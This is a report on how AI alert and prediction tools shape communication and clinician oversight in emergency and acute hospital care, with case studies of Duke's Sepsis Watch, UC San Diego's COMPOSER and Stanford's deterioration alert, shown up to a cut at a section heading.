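# How AI tools affect clinical communication and clinician oversight in acute care

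## How acute care teams communicate, and what it takes to supervise an AI tool

Acute care is the treatment of sudden or worsening illness, where delays of minutes to hours matter. It includes emergency calls, ambulances, emergency departments, intensive care units and ordinary wards where patients unexpectedly get worse. Hospitals and ambulance services now use artificial intelligence (AI) in all of these settings. Some tools estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Others analyse emergency calls as they happen, suggest which patient nurses should see first, recommend treatments or draft clinical notes.

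An accurate AI tool can still achieve nothing, because a person has to receive its output, tell someone else and act. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) argues that many more tools fail because of bad implementation than because of a weak model. The two parts of implementation that matter most here are communication (who speaks to whom, when, and with what authority) and clinician oversight, which is a clinician's real ability to notice, judge and correct an AI output before it affects a patient. A clinician can easily be formally responsible for an output without having that ability.

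### From the emergency call to intensive care

DCP3, an international handbook on health priorities, reproduces the World Health Organization's framework for emergency care, which covers care from the scene through transport to the hospital. One hypothetical patient on that route is a 74-year-old woman whose daughter finds her feverish and confused.

The daughter rings the emergency number. The call taker must decide from her voice alone how urgent the call is and what to send. The paramedics learn far more when they see the tablets on the kitchen table, hear how fast the confusion came on and measure a low blood pressure. Their service's protocols let them start some treatment, but much of the treatment has to wait for a doctor.

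Ambulance crews who are worried enough about a patient phone ahead to the emergency department. *What factors predict ambulance prealerts to the emergency department?* counted 142,795 of these pre-alerts among 1,363,274 patients whom three UK ambulance services took to hospital in a year, or 10.5%. The patient's condition was the strongest predictor of a pre-alert, but rates also varied across and within the services. For *Understanding good communication in ambulance pre-alerts to the emergency department*, Sampson, O'Hara and colleagues (2025) interviewed 74 ambulance and emergency department staff and observed 143 pre-alerts. Crews communicated pre-alerts in markedly different ways, which affected how well the information got across.

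At the hospital door, a triage nurse takes the patient's vital signs and assigns her a priority, and the ambulance crew hands her over. A handoff transfers responsibility for a patient, and information about them, from one clinician or team to another. *Transition in care from paramedics to emergency department nurses* lists three points at which this can happen on arrival: with the triage nurse, the bedside nurse and the trauma team. According to *Perspectives of Patient Handover among Paramedics and Emergency Department Members*, staff base important early decisions mainly on what the paramedics tell them. If the paramedic forgets to mention that first low blood pressure, the hospital staff won't know about it.

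An emergency doctor then examines her and orders blood tests, fluids and antibiotics. Nurses give the treatment and spend the most time at the bedside, so they are often the first to see a change. In most hospitals, though, they cannot prescribe outside agreed protocols. University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* gives an example from intensive care. A nurse realises that nobody has prescribed insulin for a patient who will probably need it. The nurse doesn't have the authority to prescribe it, so she or he finds the doctor and explains. The doctor gives a verbal order and writes the prescription later.

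The woman next moves to intensive care. Kshatri (2026), in *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, proposes that four things must move together: the patient, the information, the working diagnosis and the responsibility for reassessing it. The scheme is Kshatri's own synthesis and nobody has validated it, but it describes concrete failures. Fluids have raised the woman's blood pressure, so a team that sees only the current reading will underestimate how ill she is. Her blood cultures are still in the laboratory, and it may be unclear who will act on the result. The label "urinary infection" was a reasonable guess two hours ago, but teams can start to treat it as fact as they pass it on, which Kshatri calls diagnostic momentum. A spoken handover offers some protection. *Effectiveness of handover practices between emergency department and intensive care unit nurses* notes that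 it lets the receiving nurse question and clarify.

Countries also differ in who takes over a patient's care. Kshatri describes American hospitals where a hospitalist, a general inpatient doctor, accepts many patients, British hospitals with a dedicated acute medicine team, and Indian hospitals where a named consultant often takes over. If the woman goes to an ordinary ward instead and gets worse there, the ward nurse can call a rapid response team, which assesses deteriorating patients outside intensive care. Doctors also hand off patients when their shifts end. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* cites estimates that 30% to 45% of emergency department handoffs leave out essential information.

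### Why this communication is fragile

Interruption is the most visible problem. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* cites an average of 9.7 interruptions an hour for emergency physicians, against 3.9 for primary care doctors. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* and found that communication was the most consistently reported source of interruptions. Interruptions were associated with heavier workload, delayed tasks and loss of information during handovers.

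Evidence that interruptions injure patients is limited. Only one of the 19 studies measured task errors directly. It found more errors when doctors were interrupted or multitasking, but it was observational. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reported three experiments that found no effect. Some interruptions are also useful. In the studies that Klanjšek and colleagues reviewed, staff interrupted one another to prevent an error or to direct a colleague to a sicker patient. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own. An AI alert is also an interruption, and its value depends on whether it gives the recipient relevant information when they can use it.

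An acute care team may not have existed the day before. ACEP Now (2025), a magazine for American emergency physicians, uses Harvard professor Amy Edmondson's term "teaming" for work among people who assemble, adapt and disband within a shift. Such groups depend on psychological safety, the confidence that one can speak up without punishment or ridicule. Hierarchy makes speaking up harder, particularly for a junior nurse who has never met the senior doctor.

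Acute care teams also work in parallel. The doctor has several patients at once, while a nurse, a laboratory and perhaps two specialists each have part of the information about any one of them. Hospitals introduced electronic health records partly to bring that information together. According to ACEP Now, the records often isolated people instead, keeping clinicians at keyboards when they might have been talking at the bedside. That is a worrying precedent for AI tools, which come with the same promise.

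### Four kinds of AI output

Abdelqader and colleagues sort clinical AI by function into diagnostic, predictive, generative, operational and patient-facing tools. For understanding communication, it is more useful to sort tools by what they add to the conversation among staff, which may be a risk score, a recommendation, drafted text or an automatic action.

A risk score is a number or coloured flag that indicates a risk, such as a high chance of sepsis in the next few hours. It doesn't specify what to do, or often who should do it, so somebody has to pass it on to a person who can act. A score with no linked action tends to be overlooked among the many other figures in the record.

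A recommendation names an action, such as giving a patient a higher triage priority or starting antibiotics. Software that produces patient-specific scores or recommendations is called clinical decision support. A clinician overrides it by deciding not to follow its output or a protocol that the output triggers. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but overriding it means extra documentation, a patient to reassure and liability if the tool was right.

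Drafted text comes from a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can summarise records, write documents and answer clinical questions. Its output may replace something a clinician would have written or said. Errors can be hard to notice in fluent prose, and nothing in the text shows that something has been left out. To find an omission, the reader has to go back to the record or the patient, which takes up some of the time the draft was meant to save.

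*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* separates human-in-the-loop use, in which staff review an output before deciding what to do with it, from human-on-the-loop use, in which the tool starts an action and staff check afterwards. The University of York illustrates human-on-the-loop use with a design for an insulin pump that adjusts doses by itself. When the pump can no longer control the patient's blood sugar, it must hand the task to a nurse, so its designers have to decide when to hand over, to whom and with what information. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* lists what a supervisor of such systems needs to know beyond whether one piece of advice is sound: the system's current state, the actions it has already taken, the next steps and the conditions for stopping it.

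The boundaries between these kinds depend on local policy. For example, if a hospital attaches a mandatory protocol to a risk score, the score functions much like an order.

### What oversight needs

Abdelqader and colleagues open with a scene in which an algorithm flags a ward patient for possible sepsis at two in the morning. The patient has no fever and looks well, and this is the third sepsis alert of the shift. The clinician has seconds to decide whether to trust the alert.

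Putting a clinician there does not ensure that anyone is supervising the algorithm. In a commentary summarised by Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four conditions for supervision: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. *Beyond Automation* gives a similar list and adds information and independence. On the night ward, these conditions amount to five requirements.

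Supervising an AI tool takes time, because a clinician cannot examine a patient in seconds. It also takes information that does not come from the tool. A nurse can count the patient's breaths and feel whether the skin is cold, but a doctor at home who sees only the tool's score has nothing to compare it with. Finally, it takes skill with both the illness and the software. Stanford Medicine (2025), reporting on a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA*, says future clinicians will have to learn when to trust algorithms and when to challenge them. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that prolonged reliance on AI can erode clinical skills, and that clinicians who let AI write their notes may remember less about the patient.

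Clinicians' authority to disagree has to be built into the software as well as written into policy. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, 40% of nurses at facilities with predictive scores said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. The fifth requirement, which gets less attention, is a way for clinicians to learn how the case turned out. If a nurse dismisses an alert, goes home at seven, and the patient moves to intensive care at noon, she will learn from it only if somebody tells her. Clinicians learn even less from the alerts they accept, since a patient who recovers on antibiotics might have recovered without them.

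Hospitals have to arrange all this in advance. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* asks them to specify who reviews an output, when, with what information and with what power to reverse it. European law also imposes similar duties. Human factors, the study of how people, tasks, tools, organisations and surroundings interact, has formal methods for planning such work, including SEIPS and FRAM.

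### Four concepts for judging how oversight fails

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct. It depends on both the tool and how common the illness is. Suppose a sepsis tool catches 80% of septic patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, a positive predictive value of 47%. On wards where only 10 in 1,000 have sepsis, the same tool raises 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and the value drops to about 7%.

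Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians respond less to alerts after many have been false or unhelpful. For example, a nurse who has been called to three well patients may be slower to reach a fourth who has sepsis. False or unhelpful alerts are common. Abdelqader and colleagues report an external test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had deployed. The model generated alerts on 18% of all hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

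Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it omits, when other evidence should have prompted a different decision. In the University of York's example, the insulin pump has managed septic patients well before but does not detect that this one needs tighter control, and a nurse who trusts the pump leaves the dose unchanged. The clearest measurement comes from outside acute care. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The high error rate and the simulated tool mean these figures will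 not carry over to a real ward, but long experience did not fully protect readers from the bias.

Better accuracy fixes alert fatigue, which leads people to ignore correct alerts, but not automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's mistaken advice. AHRQ notes that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly and that time pressure makes over-reliance worse.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The intensive care nurse who receives the feverish woman perceives a normal blood pressure. She understands what that reading means only if she knows that the patient arrived in shock and needed a lot of fluid. She can then anticipate that the pressure may fall again.

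### Two expectations

The hope is that AI will give the whole team the same picture of the patient and free up time to talk. ACEP Now suggests that physicians freed from routine tasks may spend less time at the screen and more with their colleagues on the floor. Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?* describes a tool that drafts the nurse's shift report from the record, so that the report depends less on memory. St George's, a London hospital, reports that an AI note-taking pilot in its emergency department saved each clinician 47 minutes a shift.

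Departments may use the saved minutes to see more patients. The same announcement credits the tool with a 13.4% rise in patient capacity per shift, and a department with a full waiting room has good reason to spend the time that way. Much of the wider optimism about AI tools is also untested. Henzler, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on artificial intelligence in patient care*, reviewed 72 studies of staff opinion. The hopes staff reported included better teamwork and coordination, but 62 of the studies asked about hypothetical or scenario-based uses, and only one came from emergency medicine.

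The worry is that AI will add interruptions, displace conversation and leave staff answering for outputs they cannot check. In the National Nurses United survey, about 12% of nurses said AI helped generate their handoffs. Among nurses whose employers used such automated reports, 48% said the reports did not match their own assessments. A union official described reports that left out a patient's Covid infection or severely weakened immune system. The union surveyed only its own members and was campaigning for a pause on these tools, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the complaint is specific enough to test.

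Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a *Lancet* viewpoint, excerpted by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints make human review merely symbolic. A legal expert quoted in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared relying on the physician's check to a football team ordering "everybody off the field except the goalie".

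Both expectations can prove correct for the same tool. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* distinguishes AI that demands constant human attention from AI that supports that attention, for instance by checking a scan after the doctor has read it. The result depends a good deal on where the hospital places the tool in its workflow.

Whether clinicians' corrections improve matters is also disputed. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported on an opinion piece in *JAMA* arguing that AI is, or soon will be, better than doctors at many cognitive tasks, and that keeping humans in the loop may worsen outcomes. The American Medical Association insists that physicians must stay in the loop. One trial that Abdelqader and colleagues cite partly supports the *JAMA* piece. Doctors with access to an LLM diagnosed no better than doctors with conventional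 resources, and the model alone outperformed both groups. A fair test of oversight therefore has to count the correct outputs that clinicians reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

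## Sepsis Watch at Duke: nurses who telephone doctors about an AI score

Duke University Hospital, in North Carolina, built Sepsis Watch, a system for finding and treating sepsis, for its emergency department and began using it in November 2018. A computer model scores every patient's risk, and a nurse elsewhere in the hospital telephones the emergency physician about the patients with the worst scores. Two teams of social scientists followed the launch and recorded in detail how those calls went, but it is much harder to tell whether the calls saved lives.

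### From the score to the telephone call

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020), written by the system's builders, describes how Sepsis Watch works. Every hour, the model uses a patient's age, past illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication to estimate the chance that the patient will meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Separate software checks every five minutes whether any patient already meets them. A tablet shows one coloured card per patient: black for patients who meet the criteria, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low.

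A rapid response nurse carries the tablet and monitors the emergency department remotely between other duties around the hospital. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and about 7 were at high risk. The nurse reads each patient's record and calls the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient's emergency care. The physician decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis, and the nurse moves the patient's card to the matching list in the app. Patients go onto the treatment list only after the physician confirms that they need treatment.

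The nurse's job then changes from warning the physician to following up on treatment. Sepsis treatment is a "bundle" of fixed steps, including blood cultures, a blood lactate test and antibiotics. According to Duke Health, three-hour and six-hour timers start when the physician decides to treat. While they run, the rapid response team monitors the steps and helps to get them done. If a step is missing, the nurse calls the physician or the bedside nurse again.

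Duke's clinicians cared at least as much about this second half as about the prediction. They believed that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, also requires hospitals to report how often they complete the bundle. In the team's six months of baseline records, 51% of the department's sepsis patients received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, and about 9% died in hospital.

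### Why a nurse makes the call

Before Sepsis Watch, Duke had tried an automatic alert that appeared as a pop-up in the electronic record. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that it fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), an anthropologist's study of the Sepsis Watch project before its launch, reports that nurses dismissed 63.4%. The alert did not improve patient outcomes.

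The designers concluded that emergency staff already tired of alerts should not receive more. Rapid response nurses knew sepsis well, and a phone call is harder to dismiss than an on-screen alert. The designers also wanted to keep the decision with the physician. Nurses had clear instructions not to diagnose or treat sepsis on their own, and the team worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support, not a diagnostic device.

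The model's accuracy gave them another reason for caution. A patient got a red card when the score passed 60%, but the positive predictive value at that threshold was 20%, so about four in five red cards were false alarms. Anyone who read the score as a 60% chance of sepsis would have overestimated the risk threefold, which is a good reason to show staff colours instead of numbers. A pop-up with so many false alarms might well have failed as the last one did, but a nurse who has read the chart can at least tell the doctor which findings fit sepsis.

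In the first version of the workflow, nurses had to call the physician about every black and red card, even when they thought the call was pointless. They explained the model's output, and the physicians decided which alerts mattered. Sendak and colleagues report that nurses began reviewing the chart before they called, on their own initiative, so that they could answer the physician's questions. This review later became a standard step.

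The model didn't explain its scores, because clinical leaders had chosen better predictions over explanations. They reasoned that the treatment is much the same whatever caused the sepsis. Nurses therefore had to answer doctors' questions about a score that nobody could explain. Dina Sarro, a nurse who worked on the project, described in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* what happened when doctors asked why the AI had flagged a patient: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

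### What happened on the line

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of the calls. It draws on interviews with eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency physicians, held between January and April 2019 and lasting 35 minutes on average. All 15 were volunteers, and three of the nurses and one of the physicians had helped to design the system. Any resulting bias probably favours Sepsis Watch, so the complaints are more credible than the praise.

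Nurses developed routines for these calls. One described giving her name, saying she was from Sepsis Watch and asking how the physician was. She then named the patient and the bed, said the patient had come up as high risk, and mentioned something from the chart, such as a cough on arrival or antibiotics already given, before asking, "Are you thinking sepsis?" The chart detail was meant to show that this was not a cold call, and the question left the diagnosis to the physician. Other nurses began by asking whether it was a good time. They also grouped patients from one area of the department into a single call and avoided ringing just before a shift change.

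Physicians still found the calls interruptive, and too many calls told them what they already knew. One physician described the calls as "completely disruptive to workflow" and even less helpful when they brought no new information. But physicians also said that they tended to ignore pop-ups in the record, whereas a call got their attention at once and caused less alarm fatigue.

Blood cultures were the standard example. One physician was ready to bet that every order for them would bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The physician complained that the model gave blood cultures too much weight, because ordering them meant only that she or he was thinking about infection and was not worried enough to start the full bundle. The calls probably resulted from how the team had built the model. Its inputs included things that staff do when they already suspect sepsis, such as measuring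 lactate or giving antibiotics. Those inputs improved the predictions, but they also mean that an alert can repeat what the physician already suspects.

Sometimes physicians didn't answer the phone. If the physician was resuscitating another patient, a nurse might wait an hour or two, which is a large part of a four-hour warning. Nurses also often delayed calling until more results reached the record, because they felt uncomfortable judging a high-risk patient on very little information. The model was most useful early in a patient's stay, when the chart contains the least information, so waiting for more results tended to lose that advantage.

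The call also reached only the attending physician, who then had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse. One physician said that tracking them both down would be a burden. Stanford's deterioration alert, by contrast, goes to the nurse and doctor together. Follow-up at Duke had a similar problem. At first the rapid response nurse rang a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on. Sendak and colleagues soon changed this so that the call went straight to the bedside nurse.

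Some physicians were suspicious at first. Nurses recalled doctors asking who was calling and whether the call was about a lawsuit. The doctors feared a malpractice suit if they declined to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. These worries seem to have eased as nurses and doctors got used to each other, but they show how a warning can pressure a doctor to treat a patient even without an order.

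### How much the relay nurse could check

Both nurses and physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that they did not know enough to judge whether the model was valid. Nurses were more positive than physicians about its accuracy. The implementation team had given nurses data on the programme's success, while physicians were still asking to hear about the septic patients they had missed but the model had caught.

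The relay nurse had the skill and dedicated time that oversight needs, but limited independent information, because the nurse never saw the patient and the chart overlaps heavily with the data the model has already used. The physicians' notes were the main exception, and one nurse said they were what she looked for most.

The nurses had no authority over the physicians they called. One nurse said of physicians who weren't worried about sepsis, "I don't disagree with them", because they knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a screen. Another said it would be hard to press for antibiotics with doctors who did not know the nurses or what they did. Perhaps physicians should make the decision, since they have examined the patient, but this meant that the relay offered little protection when a physician wrongly dismissed a correct alert. It also offered little protection when the model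 raised no alert. One physician described at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch, and a nurse who works from coloured cards has no particular reason to open the record of a patient whose card is yellow.

The physician was therefore the real check on the model, but may have needed a few weeks to do this well. Sendak and colleagues concluded from observation and patterns of use that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted later. They do not quantify this.

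After the interviews, Duke fixed some of these problems. It stopped requiring nurses to call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or had already begun treatment, and it gave them more space for comments in the app. The change to the calling rule matters more, because nurses now did some screening of the alerts rather than only relaying them.

### "Repair work"

In *Repairing Innovation*, which the research institute Data & Society published in 2020, Elish and the sociologist Elizabeth Anne Watkins argue that a new AI system breaks existing working relationships, and that somebody has to mend them before the technology can work. They call this mending "repair work". At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of it, and it was easy to overlook because it didn't look like part of the technology.

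Sepsis Watch mainly disrupted the hierarchy between nurses and physicians. *Repairing Innovation*, Royer's (2020) summary of the report, explains that nurses were now calling senior physicians about a diagnosis, on behalf of patients the nurses had never seen. Before Sepsis Watch, the two groups had barely dealt with each other. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* gives examples of how nurses repaired the disruption, such as using what they knew of the team's schedules and asking physicians how they were to gauge their mood. According to HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, which quotes the news site STAT, this emotional effort also harmed the nurses' own well-being.

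This description is well supported. According to PS News (2023), the study lasted two years, and the Duke team reports 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an independently funded anthropologist. Sandhu and colleagues, working separately, heard about the same tactics. Their agreement adds some support, though both groups studied a small team of nurses in one hospital.

It is weaker as an explanation of why Sepsis Watch worked, if it did. Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that the system had "dramatically improved" sepsis care, but that was the opinion of people who had backed the project. In Royer's account, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the regular calls helped simply by keeping sepsis on physicians' minds, regardless of the app. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues much the same thing, and described imagining the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs looking down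 on the department. Interviews cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the calls. A hospital could try to do so, for instance by having nurses call about patients picked by a simple checklist and comparing the results.

The study also doesn't show how much of the repair work was necessary. Some of the friction came from a rule that required nurses to call about every flagged patient, including those the physician was already treating, and Duke removed that friction by changing the rule. Until then, the nurses' tact had hidden a design fault, which a hospital may never find if it simply praises that tact. The study does establish that relaying the scores takes staff time every day, on top of the roughly 8,000 hours that Duke estimated it needed to bring Sepsis Watch into use.

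### The missing results

Duke planned to evaluate the system mainly by completion of the treatment bundle, with deaths, intensive care use and length of stay as secondary measures. The team also intended to look for overtreatment. It decided against randomising patients, partly because a small group of intensively trained nurses would carry their new habits over to the comparison patients. The registered plan, as MedPath reproduces it, was to introduce the system in phases within the emergency department.

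Few results have been published. The 2020 implementation paper contains no data on clinical impact, and in January 2024 a team in San Diego wrote that Duke had not yet reported any patient outcomes. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the system, says that the hospital has doubled its three-hour bundle compliance since the launch, based on its quarterly reports to Medicare. That cannot refer to the 51% baseline, because doubling it would exceed 100%, so the official measure presumably started much lower. The comparison also covers years in which many other things about sepsis care could have changed.

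Later reviews can make the evidence look better than it is. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) credits Sepsis Watch with improving bundle compliance, but the figures it cites, 62% for timely antibiotics and 90% for blood cultures, are from before the launch.

The newest published test of Sepsis Watch, *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), covers only the model. It checked the model's predictions on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. A study of past records can show whether the scores remain accurate for other patients, but this one did not examine nurses' telephone calls to doctors.

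### COMPOSER: a bedside nurse who can stop the alert

The University of California San Diego put its own deep learning model, COMPOSER, into two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Like Sepsis Watch, it predicts sepsis four hours ahead and updates every hour. When a patient's data are too unlike the cases it was trained on, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a score. This had sharply reduced false alarms in earlier work, but COMPOSER's positive predictive value was still about 20%, the same as at Duke.

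The alert appears when the patient's emergency nurse opens the chart, and it lists the main reasons for the score. The nurse chooses one of three replies: no infection suspected, sepsis treatment or workup in progress, or "Will Notify MD Immediately". The last option opens a secure chat with the doctor. The designers chose to alert nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and might not see the pop-up for some time.

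This lets the nurse examine the patient and end the matter by deciding that there is no infection, neither of which the nurse at Duke could do. Nurses answered about 55% of San Diego's alerts by saying they would notify the doctor. They closed only 5.9% without choosing a reply, a much better response than Duke's old pop-up got. There were 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. At that rate, nurses were unlikely to tire of the alerts but also unlikely to become expert at handling them, whereas Duke sent its alerts to one nurse per shift, who got plenty of practice at calling doctors.

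The 55% counts clicks on a reply saying that the nurse would tell the doctor. Nobody recorded whether she did, or what the doctor thought of it.

Letting nurses stop alerts means that they can stop correct ones. Boussina and colleagues compared nurses' replies with the time to antibiotics among patients who turned out to have sepsis. For an 80-year-old man with typical other illnesses, their model predicts antibiotics 7.7 hours after triage if the nurse chose to notify the doctor, and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection, a reply that also silenced the alert for eight hours. Some of the gap is surely due to differences between the patients, since people with no obvious infection wait longer for antibiotics regardless of the nurse's reply.

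In the paper's table, patients whose treatment or workup was already in progress got antibiotics about as early as those whose nurse promised to notify the doctor. The nurse's message cannot have sped up treatment in the first group, and both replies may simply identify patients who looked septic. This is a reason to doubt the authors' view that faster antibiotics are a plausible mechanism for saving lives.

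### COMPOSER's mortality figures

The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from before COMPOSER's launch and 1,152 from the five months after it. In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before the launch and 9.5% afterwards, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. The headline result is larger because the researchers compared the observed rate with a forecast of mortality without COMPOSER. They made the forecast with a statistical model trained on the earlier period, adjusting for the season, how busy the departments were, how ill patients were and whether they had COVID-19. The forecast was 11.4%, with a 95% interval from 9.8% to 13.0%. The observed rate was 1.9 points lower, which corresponds to 22 extra survivors.

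More than half of the estimated benefit is therefore a rise in deaths that the model predicted but did not occur. The prediction is reasonable, since the period after the launch ran from December to April and sepsis patients do worse in winter. But the model estimated seasonal effects from less than two years of data, all of it from the pandemic.

Bundle completion rose to 53.4%, compared with a forecast of 48.4%, and improved at both hospitals. Mortality fell significantly at the safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with few other options, but not at the specialist academic one. The safety-net hospital may have had more room to improve, but chance could also produce this pattern in two hospitals over five months.

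Both departments switched on the alert at the same time, so the study had no comparison group from the same period. The launch also included training sessions and regular feedback to nurses, so the study tested the alert combined with a wider sepsis campaign. Boussina and colleagues concede that a burst of attention might fade. They also did not look at patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics unnecessarily. In Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024), one of the study's authors put the benefit at about 60 lives a year, and an outside researcher had no major concerns about the method. But that figure is extrapolated from 22 lives in five months, and the interval around the effect runs from 0.3 to 3.5 points.

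Even so, this is better evidence than Duke has published. It suggests that a carefully introduced alert for nurses is fairly likely to help staff complete more of the sepsis bundle, and there is some reason to hope that it also reduces deaths.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most research on sepsis alerts still measures only accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review from August 2025, found that only three of 11 studies had measured what happened to real patients. One appears to be the COMPOSER study. Another followed TREWS, an alert used at several American hospitals, and found that patients did better when a clinician confirmed the alert. That study was not randomised either.

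The third was a randomised trial at one centre in Thailand, which assigned clusters of patients to a machine learning alert or to conventional care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. Because the trial was randomised, it is the clearest evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. It compared having an alert with having none, so it does not show who should receive the alert.

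Who should receive the alerts remains an open question. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review from July 2026, the literature is inconsistent on whether they should go to nurses, physicians or rapid response teams. To test whether a nurse relay helps, a hospital would have to send half of the same model's alerts through a nurse and half straight to the doctor. None of the evaluations of Sepsis Watch or COMPOSER did this. The case for a human relay rests on physicians' stated preference for calls over pop-ups, the high response rate in San Diego and the failure of Duke's earlier alert. It also assumes that the nurse is free to say no, but in the Nevada case described in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, a colleague passed the sepsis flag to the bedside nurse as an instruction.

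*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, published in 2025, describes a new version of San Diego's model that lowers the threshold for concern from 0.6 to 0.5 and uses an LLM to read the clinical notes when the score is uncertain. The notes contain much of what a Duke nurse looked for before calling a doctor, so the software is taking over part of the chart review. If it does that well, nurses will get fewer pointless alerts. They will also have less independent information to check the software against, because it will already have used the notes.

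In a study that UC San Diego Health (2026) announced in June, LLMs assessed the care of patients with severe sepsis and sent targeted feedback to the staff who had treated them. Duke's emergency physicians had asked for similar feedback in 2019 on the cases they had missed.

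## Stanford's deterioration alert: one message that asks nurse and doctor to meet

At Duke, a nurse elsewhere in the hospital phoned the doctor with the warning. In January 2021, Stanford Hospital in California began testing an alert on its general medical wards that goes directly to a patient's nurse and doctor at the same time, with instructions to discuss the patient. The alert covers deterioration of any kind. The score behind it is not very accurate, but the alert's designers thought accuracy mattered less than getting the nurse and doctor to talk.

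### From the score to the huddle

The score is the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the electronic health records that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) reports that hundreds of hospitals have adopted it since its release in 2017. Every 15 minutes, the index combines 31 items from the patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments, into a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means a greater risk that the patient will need a rapid response team, move to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die.

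Stanford checked the index on 6,232 hospital stays before using it. Li, Smith and colleagues (2022), who designed Stanford's alert, explain in *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* that Epic's validation had included events soon after the score. The Stanford team thought that less than six hours' warning left too little time to act, so it counted only events 6 to 18 hours later. The index did worse on this stricter test than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the team chose, 65, one in five flagged patients deteriorated within that window, and the index flagged only one in five of all the patients who deteriorated within it. Most clinicians in a focus group said they would still want the alert.

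The alert puts a flag beside the patient's name and a banner in the chart, and sends a message to the phones of the patient's nurse and junior doctors. The message gives the risk of needing intensive care or a rapid response team as 1 in 5 over the next 6 to 18 hours. Staff do not see the patient's index score. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021), the plan for evaluating the project, explains that the index was too weak to justify showing the score, and that staff might have assumed a patient at 80 was in more danger than one at 70.

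According to a Stanford workflow handout, the nurse and a second nurse should first assess the patient and judge whether the alert makes sense. The nurse and doctor then hold a brief huddle, in person or by phone. Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023) gives them two hours to do this. The nurse describes any concerns, the doctor suggests why the patient might get worse, and they agree on a response. A checklist offers optional responses, such as new orders, a consultation with the intensive care team or a talk with the patient about the goals of treatment.

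Afterwards, the nurse records who took part and what they decided, and the doctor records the likely cause. The phone message goes out only the first time the index flags a patient in any 24 hours. If the patient is still at high risk a day later, the record prompts another huddle.

### Why a weak score might still help

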